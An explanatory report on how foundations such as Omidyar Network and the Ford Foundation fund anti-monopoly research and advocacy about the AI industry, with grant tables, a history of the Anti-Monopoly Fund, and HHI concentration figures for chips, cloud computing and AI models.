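# Philanthropic funding of anti-monopoly and corporate-power critiques of the AI industry

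## The anti-monopoly movement and how foundations came to fund it

Several American foundations pay research institutes, legal scholars and campaign groups to develop and promote the argument that the main problem with artificial intelligence is that a few very large companies control the chips, data and models it depends on. The most visible of these funders is Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The argument predates today's AI industry and grew out of the anti-monopoly movement, whose scholars and campaigners want antitrust and related law to limit corporate power itself, not only high prices. Several of the foundations now funding work on AI had already funded that movement's campaigns against Google, Facebook and Amazon.

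### Antitrust law and the quarrel over its purpose

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, prohibits certain agreements, mergers and conduct that restrict competition. In the United States it is based on the Sherman Act of 1890 and on the Clayton Act and the Federal Trade Commission Act, both of 1914. Congress wrote all three in general terms and, according to the FTC's guide to them, left the courts to decide which practices are illegal. The law can therefore change a good deal when judges' views change, without any vote in Congress.

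Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between firms. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing between competitors, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others under a "rule of reason", examining the firms' market power (their ability to raise prices, lower quality or exclude rivals without losing business) and the agreement's actual effect on competition. Section 2 covers monopolisation, which requires more than having a monopoly. A plaintiff has to show both monopoly power, which courts usually infer from a market share of at least 60% protected by high barriers to entry, and exclusionary conduct, which means shutting out rivals by something other than a better product or sharper business sense.

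The Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. When two competitors merge, the agencies begin with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of every firm in the market. A market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 30 and 10 per cent has an HHI of 900 + 900 + 900 + 100, or 2,800. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025), the agencies' 2023 guidelines presume a merger unlawful if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100, though the companies may rebut the presumption. Mergers between a supplier and its customer don't change these shares, and the agencies challenge them less often. Their concern with these mergers is foreclosure, where the merged firm uses its control of a needed input or sales channel to shut out rivals at another stage.

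This leaves open what counts as harm. In the 1950s and 1960s, enforcers intervened readily, and protecting small businesses and dispersing economic power were accepted reasons for doing so. From the 1970s, the courts moved to the consumer-welfare standard, which judges conduct by its effect on prices, output, quality and innovation. Much of the reasoning came from the Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers who held that markets tend to correct themselves and that many suspect practices have innocent explanations. Barry Lynn, a former journalist and one of the movement's founders, complained to the reporter John Freund that "we didn't change any of the laws", only the philosophy for reading them. In *Anti-Monopoly Money* (Freund, 2019), Lynn dates the change to the Reagan administration.

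Lynn's side of the argument is called "neo-Brandeisian", after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. Its members also count effects on workers, rival firms and democracy. An obvious objection is that no judge can weigh a lower price against a healthier democracy. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The New Merger Guidelines*, an essay that favours the movement, replies that judges don't need to, because Congress has already decided that rivalry between firms serves all of these ends. On this view, a court only has to ask whether the conduct reduces rivalry. That makes the standard easier to apply than its critics suppose, but it relies heavily on one reading of what Congress wanted.

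The two standards treat a free service such as Google's search engine differently. In 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for using its dominance in search to hold back competing shopping-comparison services. Because searching is free, a critic using the consumer-welfare standard can't point to a higher price for it, and must show that results got worse, that innovation slowed or that shoppers paid more for their goods. Google may answer that people like having its own listings at the top of the page, and it wins if that convenience outweighs the harm. Under the standard in the Institute for New Economic Thinking essay, driving out rivals is presumed harmful without any such proof, and convenience is no defence unless the practice itself makes the market more competitive.

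The prevailing standard can reach free services. It takes quality and innovation into account, and American district courts have found in two cases that Google unlawfully monopolised markets in online search and advertising technology. The Institute for New Economic Thinking essay concedes that either standard can go with strong or weak enforcement. The standards differ in the burden of proof and in which justifications they accept. Courts have so far not changed their approach to either, and the Congressional Research Service finds that aims beyond economic welfare have little influence on the outcome of antitrust cases. The neo-Brandeisians are therefore seeking to change the law as judges apply it, which is slow and expensive.

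### The AI supply chain

In AI, the same questions come up at several stages of production at once. *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, by the Bank for International Settlements economists Gambacorta and Shreeti, divides the industry into five layers: specialised chips, cloud computing, training data, general-purpose models and applications. The most important chips are graphics processors, which can do thousands of calculations simultaneously. Cloud companies put these chips in data centres and rent out the computing power. Developers use it to train large models on text, images, audio and video, some of it public and some of it private property. Applications such as ChatGPT run on these models. A vertically integrated company, meaning one that works at several layers, may sell cloud computing to a firm whose models compete with its own. It could then cut off that rival's access to computing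 power or offer it worse terms, which is known in antitrust as foreclosure.

### Google, New America and the Open Markets Institute

In 2017 Lynn was running the Open Markets programme at New America, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, and put out a statement applauding the European decision to fine Google $2.7 billion. Google had given New America more than $21 million, according to Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017). Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, was also a donor, and the think tank's main conference room was called the "Eric Schmidt Ideas Lab". Lynn's statement disappeared from New America's website and came back a few hours later without explanation, according to the original New York Times story, as relayed in the Benton Institute's *Google Critic Ousted From New America*. A couple of days later New America's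 president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, told Lynn to leave, and the Open Markets team left too.

The two sides have never agreed on the reason for the dismissal. Lynn says that Schmidt complained to Slaughter about the statement and that this led to the dismissal. Farrell wrote in *A liberal think tank has just pushed out an employee* that Schmidt had emailed Slaughter to express unhappiness, but that both denied any link with the decision. Slaughter blamed "dishonest" professional behaviour and accused Lynn of a planned campaign against New America's reputation. She also acknowledged a basic tension between private donors and intellectual independence, as Morris (2017) reported in *'Censored' by Google, Barry Lynn Doubles Down on Anti-Monopoly Crusade*. The timing supports Lynn's account but does not prove it.

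The break did not hurt Lynn financially. The programme's revenue had peaked at just over $900,000 in 2016. As the independent Open Markets Institute, it expected more than $3 million in 2020, according to an internal document that McCabe (2019) described in the New York Times. The institute, the movement's best-known research group, now relied on foundation grants. The Knight Foundation, which mainly supports journalism, had given it $2 million to study how concentration among technology platforms affects the news media, and the Ford Foundation had added $200,000 for work on technology monopolies and workers.

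### The Anti-Monopoly Fund

In May 2019 Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, argued in the New York Times that the government should break up the company. He also began approaching donors that spring, which led to the Anti-Monopoly Fund opening in October 2019 with an initial commitment of $10 million. The fund was housed at the Economic Security Project, which Hughes had helped start in 2016 and which had previously worked mostly on guaranteed income. Several donors pooled their money in the fund, and its staff chose the grantees.

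Omidyar Network put in $1 million. The Hewlett Foundation contributed $650,000 for twelve months through the Hopewell Fund, a nonprofit that received the money on the project's behalf, according to Hewlett's *Hopewell Fund* grant entry. The Ford Foundation approved $1 million in October 2019, another $1 million in April 2021, $975,000 in March 2022 and $750,000 that August, for a total of $3.725 million. The Economic Security Project's *Anti-Monopoly Fund to take on corporate influence and rebuild civic power* (2019) also lists the financier George Soros's Open Society Foundations, the Knight Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation among the early partners.

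Anamitra Deb, who oversaw technology and antitrust work at Omidyar Network, gave Freund a practical reason for pooling money: small groups could apply in one place instead of approaching each foundation separately. Deb also thought it helped that many of the donors had technology money behind them, which lent the effort the "credibility of insider knowledge", as The Washington Post's *Facebook co-founder and critic Chris Hughes spearheads a $10 million 'anti-monopoly' fund* (2019) reported. The $10 million was small compared with the roughly $1.7 billion that companies and their lobbying organisations had spent in Washington in about the previous six months.

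The Anti-Monopoly Fund's first grants, in December 2019, came to about $3 million for 16 organisations. Open Markets received money for opinion polling. The Revolving Door Project was to track officials who move between the antitrust agencies and the firms they police, and Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, was to press for new rules in Congress and with state attorneys general. Grants also went to Athena, a coalition of more than forty organisations that campaigned against Amazon; to Yale's Thurman Arnold Project, which studies competition policy; and to a Museum of Capitalism event where visitors played the board game Anti-Monopoly. Most of the Fund's grants were between $25,000 and $300,000, according to the Economic Security Project's *Anti-Monopoly Fund announces first round of investments* (2019).

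The mixture followed the model of the conservative legal movement, which had spent thirty years putting its own view of antitrust into the courts. Tim Wu, a law professor and a leading neo-Brandeisian, told McCabe that it had "won almost every one of those battles". Wu had helped to write a list of the precedents the anti-monopoly movement wanted courts to overturn, and suggested using it to test judicial nominees. Not every donor shared this aim. Sam Gill, an executive at Knight, said the foundation had taken no position on whether there should be an anti-monopoly movement, and wanted research into the questions that the big technology companies raised.

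The Fund's organisers meant to close it in 2021, but the pandemic delayed some of its work and donors wanted to carry on. Chao (2022), in *From Moment to Movement*, the Fund's review of itself, counts $11.34 million spent by the summer of 2022. Of this, $9.74 million went out in 122 grants to 81 organisations and individuals, and a donation from Hughes covered the running costs of about $1.6 million. The grants divide as follows:

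| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Policy analysis and development | $4.16 million |
| Organising workers, small businesses and racial justice groups | $3.91 million |
| Academic research | $1.27 million |
| Changing public narratives and culture | $0.40 million |

About 30% of the grant money passed through the Fund's 501(c)(4) arm, a type of nonprofit that US tax law allows to lobby far more freely than a charity. The Fund also helped launch organisations including the American Economic Liberties Project and, jointly with Omidyar Network, the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigned for antitrust bills aimed at large technology companies.

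Chao, who ran the Fund's anti-monopoly programme, gives grantees and partners much of the credit for a "sea change" in Washington, and points to the House antitrust subcommittee's 451-page report of October 2020 on Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. Eight people from the Fund's network testified to that inquiry, including one who then worked for Omidyar Network. But the 16-month inquiry began in about June 2019, before the Fund existed, and federal and state investigations of Google and Facebook were also under way by the time the Fund made its first grants. The money clearly helped to staff a movement that was already gaining ground. How much further it pushed that movement is hard to say, and a funder's review of its own grants is not a reliable way to judge. Chao acknowledges that the Fund made no renewable multi-year grants, which new organisations need most, and that interest came mainly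 from progressive and centre-left groups.

### Omidyar Network

Pierre and Pam Omidyar, who still fund Omidyar Network, founded it in 2004 in the belief that technology would widen access and opportunity. In 2018, under a new head, Mike Kubzansky, it carried out its first strategic review in ten years. By then, according to *Inside the Omidyar Network, New Thinking About a Changed World*, its leaders connected the rise of illiberal politics with capitalism's failure to spread prosperity, and saw technology amplifying grievances and spreading disinformation. Omidyar Network made its grant to the Anti-Monopoly Fund in 2019. In 2020 it published arguments of its own, including a paper called "Unchecked Power" and a roadmap for an antitrust case against Google's advertising business. It has funded work on generative AI since 2023. Michele Jawando, a civil rights lawyer and former Google executive,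 succeeded Kubzansky in 2026. The news agency AP, whose AI coverage Omidyar Network helps fund, counts it among the best-funded organisations trying to reduce Silicon Valley's control over the technology.

An ordinary private foundation in the United States mostly gives grants from an endowment, and tax law penalises it for earmarking money for lobbying. Omidyar Network combines a foundation of that kind with a limited liability company, which can invest in start-ups and support 501(c)(4) groups that campaign for legislation. Omidyar Network's *How We Invest* calls this arrangement a "dual checkbook". Since 2004 the two entities have committed more than $1.94 billion, including over $1.12 billion in grants to nonprofits and over $739 million in for-profit investments. Some grants fund a single project, while others provide general support, which the recipient may spend on any of its work.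 According to Omidyar Network's *Who We Are*, grantees keep full control of their priorities and public statements. In 2024, while it was funding critics of concentration in the AI industry, Omidyar Network also led a consortium of philanthropies that invested in Anthropic, one of the industry's leading companies.

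## Who funds the AI work, and what the grants pay for

### Omidyar Network's $30 million

On 5 December 2023 Omidyar Network committed an initial $30 million to what it called the responsible development of generative AI. Omidyar Network (2023) referred to the OpenAI board's dismissal and reinstatement of its chief executive, Sam Altman, a few weeks earlier, and said it did not want the technology's future defined by the "market considerations of a few dominant players". Vice President Kamala Harris had announced in November that ten foundations would put more than $200 million into AI in the public interest. Omidyar Network's money was the first to appear, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

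Only one of the three aims of Omidyar Network's $30 million commitment concerned competition. Another was to involve a wider range of people in designing and debating AI. For this, Omidyar Network funded Humane Intelligence, which organises public exercises to find faults in AI systems, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which was to hold assemblies on how AI should be governed. The third aim was for workers to share in the gains from AI, and the main named partner for this was the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions.

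Omidyar Network had two main partners for the one aim that concerned competition and concentrated power. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, was to study oversight of the technology industry and the concentration of power within it. Economic Security Project Action, the advocacy arm of the organisation that had housed the Anti-Monopoly Fund, was to draft proposals for governing AI with the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university centre. These would include a public option, meaning publicly owned or controlled computing power, data or models offered alongside private ones. Omidyar Network did not say how much either partner would get.

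Even this part of the commitment funded a mix of work, including outside audits of AI systems, open-source models, and stakes in venture capital funds whose companies use generative AI for medical diagnosis, chip design and electric-car batteries. Improving car batteries has no obvious effect on the market position of Google or Microsoft. Omidyar Network published no breakdown of the $30 million, so outsiders can tell only that the anti-monopoly share was well short of the total.

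Omidyar Network's motive may have been closer to the anti-monopoly argument than its grants were. A spokesperson told Axios that concern about highly concentrated AI markets was one reason for the commitment, along with Congress's slowness to act. But the focus groups Omidyar Network commissioned to help choose projects gave priority to racial bias, deepfakes and intellectual property protection, all ahead of any risk to human survival.

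Omidyar Network's 2024 tax return (Form 990-PF) lists every grant its charitable foundation paid that year, $38.1 million in all. The American Economic Liberties Project received $350,000, the Open Markets Institute $300,000 and AI Now $150,000. Together, these grants came to $800,000, or 2.1% of the total. Public Knowledge, another group from the Anti-Monopoly Fund's first round, received $150,000, which raises the share to 2.5%. Much larger grants included $3 million to a project called the Trust for Civic Infrastructure, $1.25 million to the Santa Fe Institute for research on political economies, and $1.1 million to a coalition for workers' power in California.

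Grants that mention AI in their stated purpose totalled roughly $2.6 million. The largest grant to any AI organisation, $405,859, went to the Partnership on AI, a forum for companies, academics and campaigners. Some of the other money paid for alternatives to the big companies' products. EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory that publishes its models openly, received $250,000, and New York University received almost $100,000 for work on the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a federal scheme to give researchers access to computing power. A generous definition of anti-monopoly funding would include such projects because they might reduce the large companies' dominance without any lawsuit or new statute, but the 2.1% figure excludes them.

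The return also leaves out whatever Omidyar Network's other half, a limited liability company, spent that year. The company doesn't have to publish such a return, and counting its grants could raise or lower the share.

### Omidyar Network's current programme

Omidyar Network now divides its work on technology policy into online safety, competition, digital public infrastructure, and workers and jobs. Under competition, it supports groups that seek antitrust enforcement and targeted changes to the law in Washington, the states and Europe. It also helps smaller technology companies explain to policymakers how larger rivals' conduct affects them. It argues on patriotic grounds that open markets keep America ahead in technology, protect national security and help with "winning" the AI race. AI Now, which Omidyar Network lists among its partners, is much blunter and warns of a move "from surveillance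 monopolies to AI monopolies".

Omidyar Network's work on digital public infrastructure also promotes a public option. It argues that governments should own and control some AI infrastructure, because a public owner can pursue goals other than profit and can give access to start-ups, researchers and communities. Omidyar Network supports projects that widen access to computing power and data, and it follows trade negotiations because trade agreements can affect competition policy. Both lines of work appear in the policy priorities it published in 2025, which include curbing big tech's "outsized power and influence" and setting up public options.

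Groups cannot apply for this money. Omidyar Network finds its own grantees through research, existing partners and other funders. Its programme and policy staff make most of the decisions, though an investment committee that includes board members may review an award, depending on its size and type. The average investment in 2023 and 2024 was $205,000. Not taking applications is somewhat at odds with an Omidyar executive's earlier praise of the Anti-Monopoly Fund for giving small groups one place to apply.

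Omidyar Network has ample money to give. It held $412.8 million in assets at the end of 2025, up from $382.5 million a year earlier, according to its audited accounts (Omidyar Network, 2026). In 2024 it gave away about twice what tax law required.

On 11 March 2026 Omidyar Network (2026) named Michele Jawando as its next chief executive. Jawando had run its programmes since 2021 and become president in 2025. Omidyar Network says she was central to designing its current strategy, so a major change of direction was unlikely. Her predecessor, Mike Kubzansky, left to build a new organisation for AI investment in the public interest.

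Jawando told AP that the focus would be bringing a more diverse set of people and coalitions into decisions about AI. The plans AP reported include working with state legislatures, consulting underrepresented communities more and looking for models of responsible data centres. None is an antitrust campaign, and Kubzansky said Jawando "rarely jumps to the oppositional card first". Still, Jawando objects to a handful of companies setting the limits on such powerful tools, and the competition programme remains in place.

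### What one institute received

AI Now is the easiest grantee to trace, because several foundations publish what they give it. It began at New York University, which received $250,000 on its behalf in 2019. Ford Foundation's *Core support for AI Now Institute's Policy Research Program* describes that grant as money to study AI's "impact on rights and liberties". By March 2023 the stated purpose had become "diagnosing the harms of unaccountable and concentrated power" in the technology industry, according to Ford Foundation's *Core support for AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee's research*. Foundations often take such wording from the applicant's proposal, so the change doesn't prove that Ford set the agenda, but it does show that the emphasis shifted between 2019 and 2023.

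Ford approved $300,000 under the second description and added $275,000 in February 2024, for a total of $575,000 over the two years to March 2025. AI Now did not yet have charitable status, so the money went to its fiscal sponsor, Aspiration, a nonprofit that accepts and administers grants for projects without that status. AI Now has since become a charity, and in November 2025 Ford gave it $367,500 directly for one year, according to Ford Foundation's *General support for research*. Humanity AI, a pooled fund of ten foundations, gave it another $500,000 in May 2026, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026).

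These grants add up to $1,442,500, less than half of the documented total of $3,892,500. Omidyar Network lists another $100,000 for AI Now in June 2023, and its foundation paid $150,000 more in 2024 and approved $200,000 for later. (The tax return lists a different recipient for the $200,000, but the address is Aspiration's and the stated purpose is AI Now.) In February 2026, the MacArthur Foundation announced $2 million to expand AI Now's work on national security, which is more than all the other grants combined.

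Even the larger figure is a minimum. According to Ford Foundation's *Grants database FAQs*, the database shows only active grants, and a grant stops being active once the grantee has met its reporting requirements. Tax returns list the missing grants, but they are filed late. An officer of Omidyar Network's foundation signed its 2024 return in November 2025. Searching recipient names for "AI Now" would also miss grants from the years when New York University or Aspiration received the money. Because the grants run for different periods, the total is a poor guide to the institute's income in any one year.

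Only Ford's grants since 2023 have a stated purpose that mentions concentrated power. They come to $942,500, about a quarter of the total. Humanity AI's grant is for research on accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government. AI Now Institute says that its funding generally supports its broad goals rather than specific projects, and that funders don't dictate its findings. If so, some of the money labelled for other subjects may pay for work on market power, though MacArthur's $2 million is designated for a particular subject.

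### The older anti-monopoly groups

Public records show little AI-specific funding for the groups that grew up with the wider movement. Ford is the largest documented funder of the Open Markets Institute, Barry Lynn's organisation, in these years. Ford Foundation's *General Support* lists $500,000 approved in October 2024 and $215,000 added in May 2025, for use until September 2026. Omidyar Network's foundation gave the institute two grants of $150,000 each in 2024, one for general operations and one for research and education on AI. Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *Open Markets Institute* lists $100,000 for work on monopoly power in international trade and $25,000 for a programme called Monopoly Elections, both from a database that goes back five years. Funders set aside $150,000 of this $1.14 million for AI, though Open Markets may well have spent more than that on the subject out of its general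 funds.

The American Economic Liberties Project, which the Anti-Monopoly Fund helped launch, relied more on Omidyar Network, at least in 2024, when it received $350,000 for general operations. Ford Foundation's *General support to challenge monopoly power over markets and society* records a grant of only $25,000, approved in April 2024 for one year. Nathan Cummings Foundation's *American Economic Liberties Project* describes support for state and federal anti-monopoly policy and for shaping the "national narrative" on corporate power, but gives neither a sum nor a date. None of these grants has AI as its stated purpose.

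Even less evidence is available about the Tech Oversight Project's funding. CPI, an antitrust news service, reported that Omidyar Network and the Economic Security Project's advocacy arm were its main funders at launch. The report gave no amounts and didn't cover later funding. The project's executive director, Sacha Haworth, wanted it to be a "direct counterweight" to lobbying groups funded by technology companies. Facebook alone spent about $20 million on lobbying in 2020. Omidyar Network's foundation made no grant to the project in 2024. If Omidyar Network was still funding it that year, the money probably came from its limited liability company.

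The Ford Foundation made its last two recorded grants to the Anti-Monopoly Fund in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT late that year. The first covered the twelve months to February 2023. The second, the $750,000 in Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Anti-Monopoly Fund*, lasted until June 2024. Neither grant description mentions AI. Ford still funds parts of the anti-monopoly movement directly. Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Athena Coalition* records a two-year, $600,000 grant, approved in October 2025, to improve anti-monopoly protections and working conditions. Athena, which campaigned against Amazon, receives the money through the Institute for Local Self-Reliance.

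### A fellowship on AI and market power

The clearest case of funding for research on market power in AI is a fellowship program that the European AI & Society Fund, a pooled fund, opened to applications in May 2024. The Open Society Foundations financed the fellowships, and the Institute of International Education administered the grants. The Fund's *Global Fellowship Program on AI & Market Power* (2024) sets a total budget of $500,000 and normally limits each person or team to $70,000. Applicants could come from any country not under US sanctions, and the Fund particularly wanted people with experience in journalism and investigation.

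Fellows had until the end of 2025 to work on one or more of four subjects:

- partnerships and minority investments between AI developers and infrastructure companies, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, which can avoid formal merger review
- how the developers of large models expect to earn back what they have spent
- what dependence on those developers does to the businesses that build on their models
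- whether open-source models and government industrial policy really challenge the large companies

Before any research had begun, the call for applications stated that "all roads lead to" a handful of the biggest technology firms, and it asked fellows to "expose" dependencies and the effects of market power. A fellow who concluded that the market was competitive would have fit poorly with that premise. The call was less settled on remedies. It warned that companies may misuse the word "open" and that public investment may benefit the largest firms, and it asked fellows to test both possibilities.

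Staff at the Fund shortlisted applications for a five-member panel. Four members came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla, the Ford Foundation and the Bank of England, and the fifth was Vera Franz, an independent philanthropy adviser who had led the creation of the programme. Ford therefore had a say in who received Open Society's money, although, as far as the call shows, it contributed none of its own.

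In November 2024, the European AI & Society Fund chose eight teams, with 14 members in total, according to its *AI & Market Power*. If they shared the whole budget, each team had $62,500 on average. Franz's *How our AI & Market Power Fellows are fighting back* describes projects that covered more ground than the call might suggest. David Widder studied cloud providers' investments, and Margarida Silva and Nicolas Eschenbaum studied the bottlenecks that model developers face. Friso Bostoen and Giorgio Monti designed a market for training data in which AI companies would have to pay journalists and other creators. A team of three asked whether open cloud computing could compete with the existing providers. Others looked at generative biology, military uses of large models and AI in energy markets.

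### The documented grants together

The table lists grants to these groups since 2023 if the funder has published both the amount and the date. For grants recorded only in Omidyar Network's tax return, the date is the year of payment.

| Funder | Grantee | Amount | Date | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | AI Now, through Aspiration | $575,000 | March 2023, increased February 2024 | Research on concentrated power in the tech industry |
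| Omidyar Network | AI Now, through Aspiration | $100,000 | June 2023 | Not given |
| Omidyar Network | AI Now, through Aspiration | $150,000 | 2024 | Support for AI Now |
| Omidyar Network | AI Now, through Aspiration | $200,000 | Approved but unpaid at end of 2024 | Support for AI Now |
| Ford Foundation | AI Now | $367,500 | November 2025 | Research on concentrated power in the tech industry |
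| MacArthur Foundation | AI Now | $2,000,000 | February 2026 | Work on national security and AI |
| Humanity AI | AI Now | $500,000 | May 2026 | Accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government |
| Omidyar Network | American Economic Liberties Project | $350,000 | 2024 | General support |
| Ford Foundation | American Economic Liberties Project | $25,000 | April 2024 | General support |
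| Omidyar Network | Open Markets Institute | $150,000 | 2024 | General support |
| Omidyar Network | Open Markets Institute | $150,000 | 2024 | Research and education on AI |
| Ford Foundation | Open Markets Institute | $715,000 | October 2024, increased May 2025 | General support |
| Ford Foundation | Athena Coalition | $600,000 | October 2025 | Anti-monopoly protections and working conditions |
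| Open Society Foundations | AI and Market Power fellows | $500,000 (budget) | 2024 | Research on market power in AI |

The rows total about $6.4 million. Only about $1.6 million of that has the stated purpose of funding research on concentrated power in the technology industry or an anti-monopoly group's work on AI. That amount covers Ford's two grants to AI Now, the fellowships, and Omidyar Network's AI grant to Open Markets. General support also pays for such work, so the true figure is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to approach $30 million.

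### How the form of a grant matters

Much of the uncertainty comes from general support. The funder's database doesn't show whether a group spent such a grant on salaries, rent or a campaign. Most groups prefer general support because they can decide how to spend it. A project grant, such as the $150,000 for Open Markets' work on AI, is easier to trace but restricts the recipient to one subject. General support gives a group this freedom only until the grant ends, and Ford's latest grant to AI Now covers one year.

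Whether a grant goes to a charity or a 501(c)(4) group affects how the money can be used and how much the public learns about it. A private foundation can't earmark money for lobbying, but it can give general support to a charity that spends part of its income on lobbying. A campaign to pass a bill is better suited to a 501(c)(4) group, which Omidyar Network can fund from its company. Omidyar Network's foundation reported no lobbying in its 2024 return, and no transfers to tax-exempt groups other than charities. The foundation and the company are formally separate, but the foundation has no paid employees, and a subsidiary of the company supplied staff and paid for legal work on the foundation's behalf. This help and other services from related parties were worth $14.6 million in 2024. The people who plan the grants can thus choose which entity pays, but the public gets a full list of grants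 only from the foundation.

Pooled funds raise a different problem, double counting. Adding Ford's $750,000 for the Anti-Monopoly Fund to the grants the Fund then made would count some of the same dollars twice. Pooling also makes a grantee's support look broader than it is. AI Now's documented money since 2023 comes from Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar Network and Humanity AI. But the first three are founding partners of Humanity AI, so if any of them reduced its support for AI work, AI Now could lose money from two of its four sources at once.

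## How concentrated the AI industry is

The groups these foundations fund start from the premise that a few very large companies control what AI depends on. This is much truer of some parts of the industry than others. Makers of chips and chip-making machines have very few rivals, cloud companies have more, and developers of AI models have the most.

### How to measure concentration

A market is concentrated when a few firms account for most of it. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the firms' squared percentage shares:

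HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is close to zero in a market of many small firms and 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, so an index of 2,500 is equivalent to four equal-sized firms.

American agencies consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024). The 1,800 threshold dates from 1982. The agencies raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and restored it in the 2023 merger guidelines. Their presumption against a merger applies if it adds more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or, under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, gives the merged firm over 30% of the market. A merger between firms with shares of *a*% and *b*%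 adds 2*ab* points. These tests are for mergers, and no American law forbids a high index in itself.

In cloud computing, for example, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 63% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Their individual shares were 29%, 20% and 13% (which add up to 62% because of rounding), so they contribute 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410 points. An equal split of the 63% would contribute the least, 3 × 21² = 1,323 points, because squaring gives extra weight to large shares. Shares of 45%, 9% and 9% would contribute 2,025 + 81 + 81 = 2,187 points, enough to make the market highly concentrated. Smaller companies add little to the total, since a rival with 4% contributes only 16 points.

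How concentrated the industry is depends on where the market's boundary lies. The U.S. Department of Justice uses a thought experiment called the hypothetical monopolist test to find that boundary. A group of products passes the test if a firm that was their only seller, now and in future, would probably impose a small but significant and lasting price increase, or otherwise worsen its terms, on at least one of them. If too many customers would go elsewhere for this to be profitable, the group is too narrow. For example, suppose one firm owned all of the most capable models that customers can use only through their developers. If it raised prices by 5% and lost money because customers moved to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then the open-weight models belong in the same market and every developer's share of it is smaller.

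### Chips and the machines that make them

The broadest set of figures comes from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The study, by an economist at the State University of New York, uses data as of July 2026 to score the industry's layers on a single concentration index. It defines most of the markets narrowly, around single production steps for which buyers have no ready substitute, and labels each figure by how directly the data measure it. Where a source lumps small firms together, the study counts them in the market total but does not square their combined share, so the resulting scores are minimums.

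| Layer | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| AI accelerators (the main processors) | One firm, 86% | at least 7,396 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip design software | Three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
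| Use of frontier models | Largest provider, 19% | 1,149 |
| Frontier models released in 2025 | Not given | about 490 |

The accelerator score is simply 86 squared, because Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share. The other scores are the study's own.

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns. Taiwan's TSMC does nearly all the advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working accelerator. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Other steps are less concentrated. Five firms sell 70% of the equipment used in chip factories, and if they were equally large they would contribute only 980 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration.

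The firm with 86% of accelerators is evidently Nvidia. The largest buyers, unlike start-ups, can reduce their dependence on it by designing their own chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its in-house processors. Companies that design their own chips still depend on TSMC for the advanced packaging that current accelerators need.

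A high index doesn't prove market power. Akimitsu acknowledges that a firm may have a large share because it is more efficient, and that it may be unable to raise prices if rivals can enter easily or its customers are powerful. ASML's share of the lithography market may well reflect its efficiency, but rivals clearly can't enter easily, and a chipmaker unhappy with ASML's terms has no other supplier.

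Further up the supply chain, the dominant party is often a country. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, which gives a concentration index of 9,804. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. In Akimitsu's analysis, a 1% rise in an input's price raises the cost of the finished product by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If a material makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price adds only about a tenth of a per cent. Gallium's share is negligible, so the danger is losing the supply altogether. That is a serious problem, but it concerns state power, while the anti-monopoly movement's argument is about companies.

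Akimitsu concludes that the public debate has focused on the least concentrated layers of the industry, and that antitrust can't reach the worst bottlenecks because they are in foreign or state hands. Both claims go somewhat too far. AI Now's researchers Vipra and Myers West had already described the supply chain for computing power as profoundly monopolised at key points in 2023, and Akimitsu cites them. Nvidia and Micron are American companies, so American antitrust law can reach them. The second claim does hold for ASML and TSMC, which are foreign, and US merger review can't create a competitor to ASML in lithography.

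### Cloud companies and the ownership of compute

The cloud market has become slightly less concentrated since the figures Akimitsu used. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy data showing that Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% in the third quarter of 2026. Those shares contribute 1,293 points to the concentration index, down from 1,410 a year earlier. Allowing for rounding, the three companies' combined share barely changed. Most of the fall in the index comes from Amazon losing share to Google, which made the three more equal in size.

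The market also has new competitors. Anthropic, with 2% of the market, and SpaceX, with 3% after buying Elon Musk's AI company xAI, entered Synergy's top ten for the first time. Total quarterly spending had grown 55% in a year, to $168 billion, which left room for small companies to expand without taking customers from Amazon. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some consolidation to follow.

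One large merger could push the cloud market past the 1,800 line. If Microsoft and Google combined their cloud businesses, the index would rise by 2 × 19 × 16 = 608 points, to about 1,900, and the new company would have 35% of the market. The agencies would presume the deal unlawful under both of their tests.

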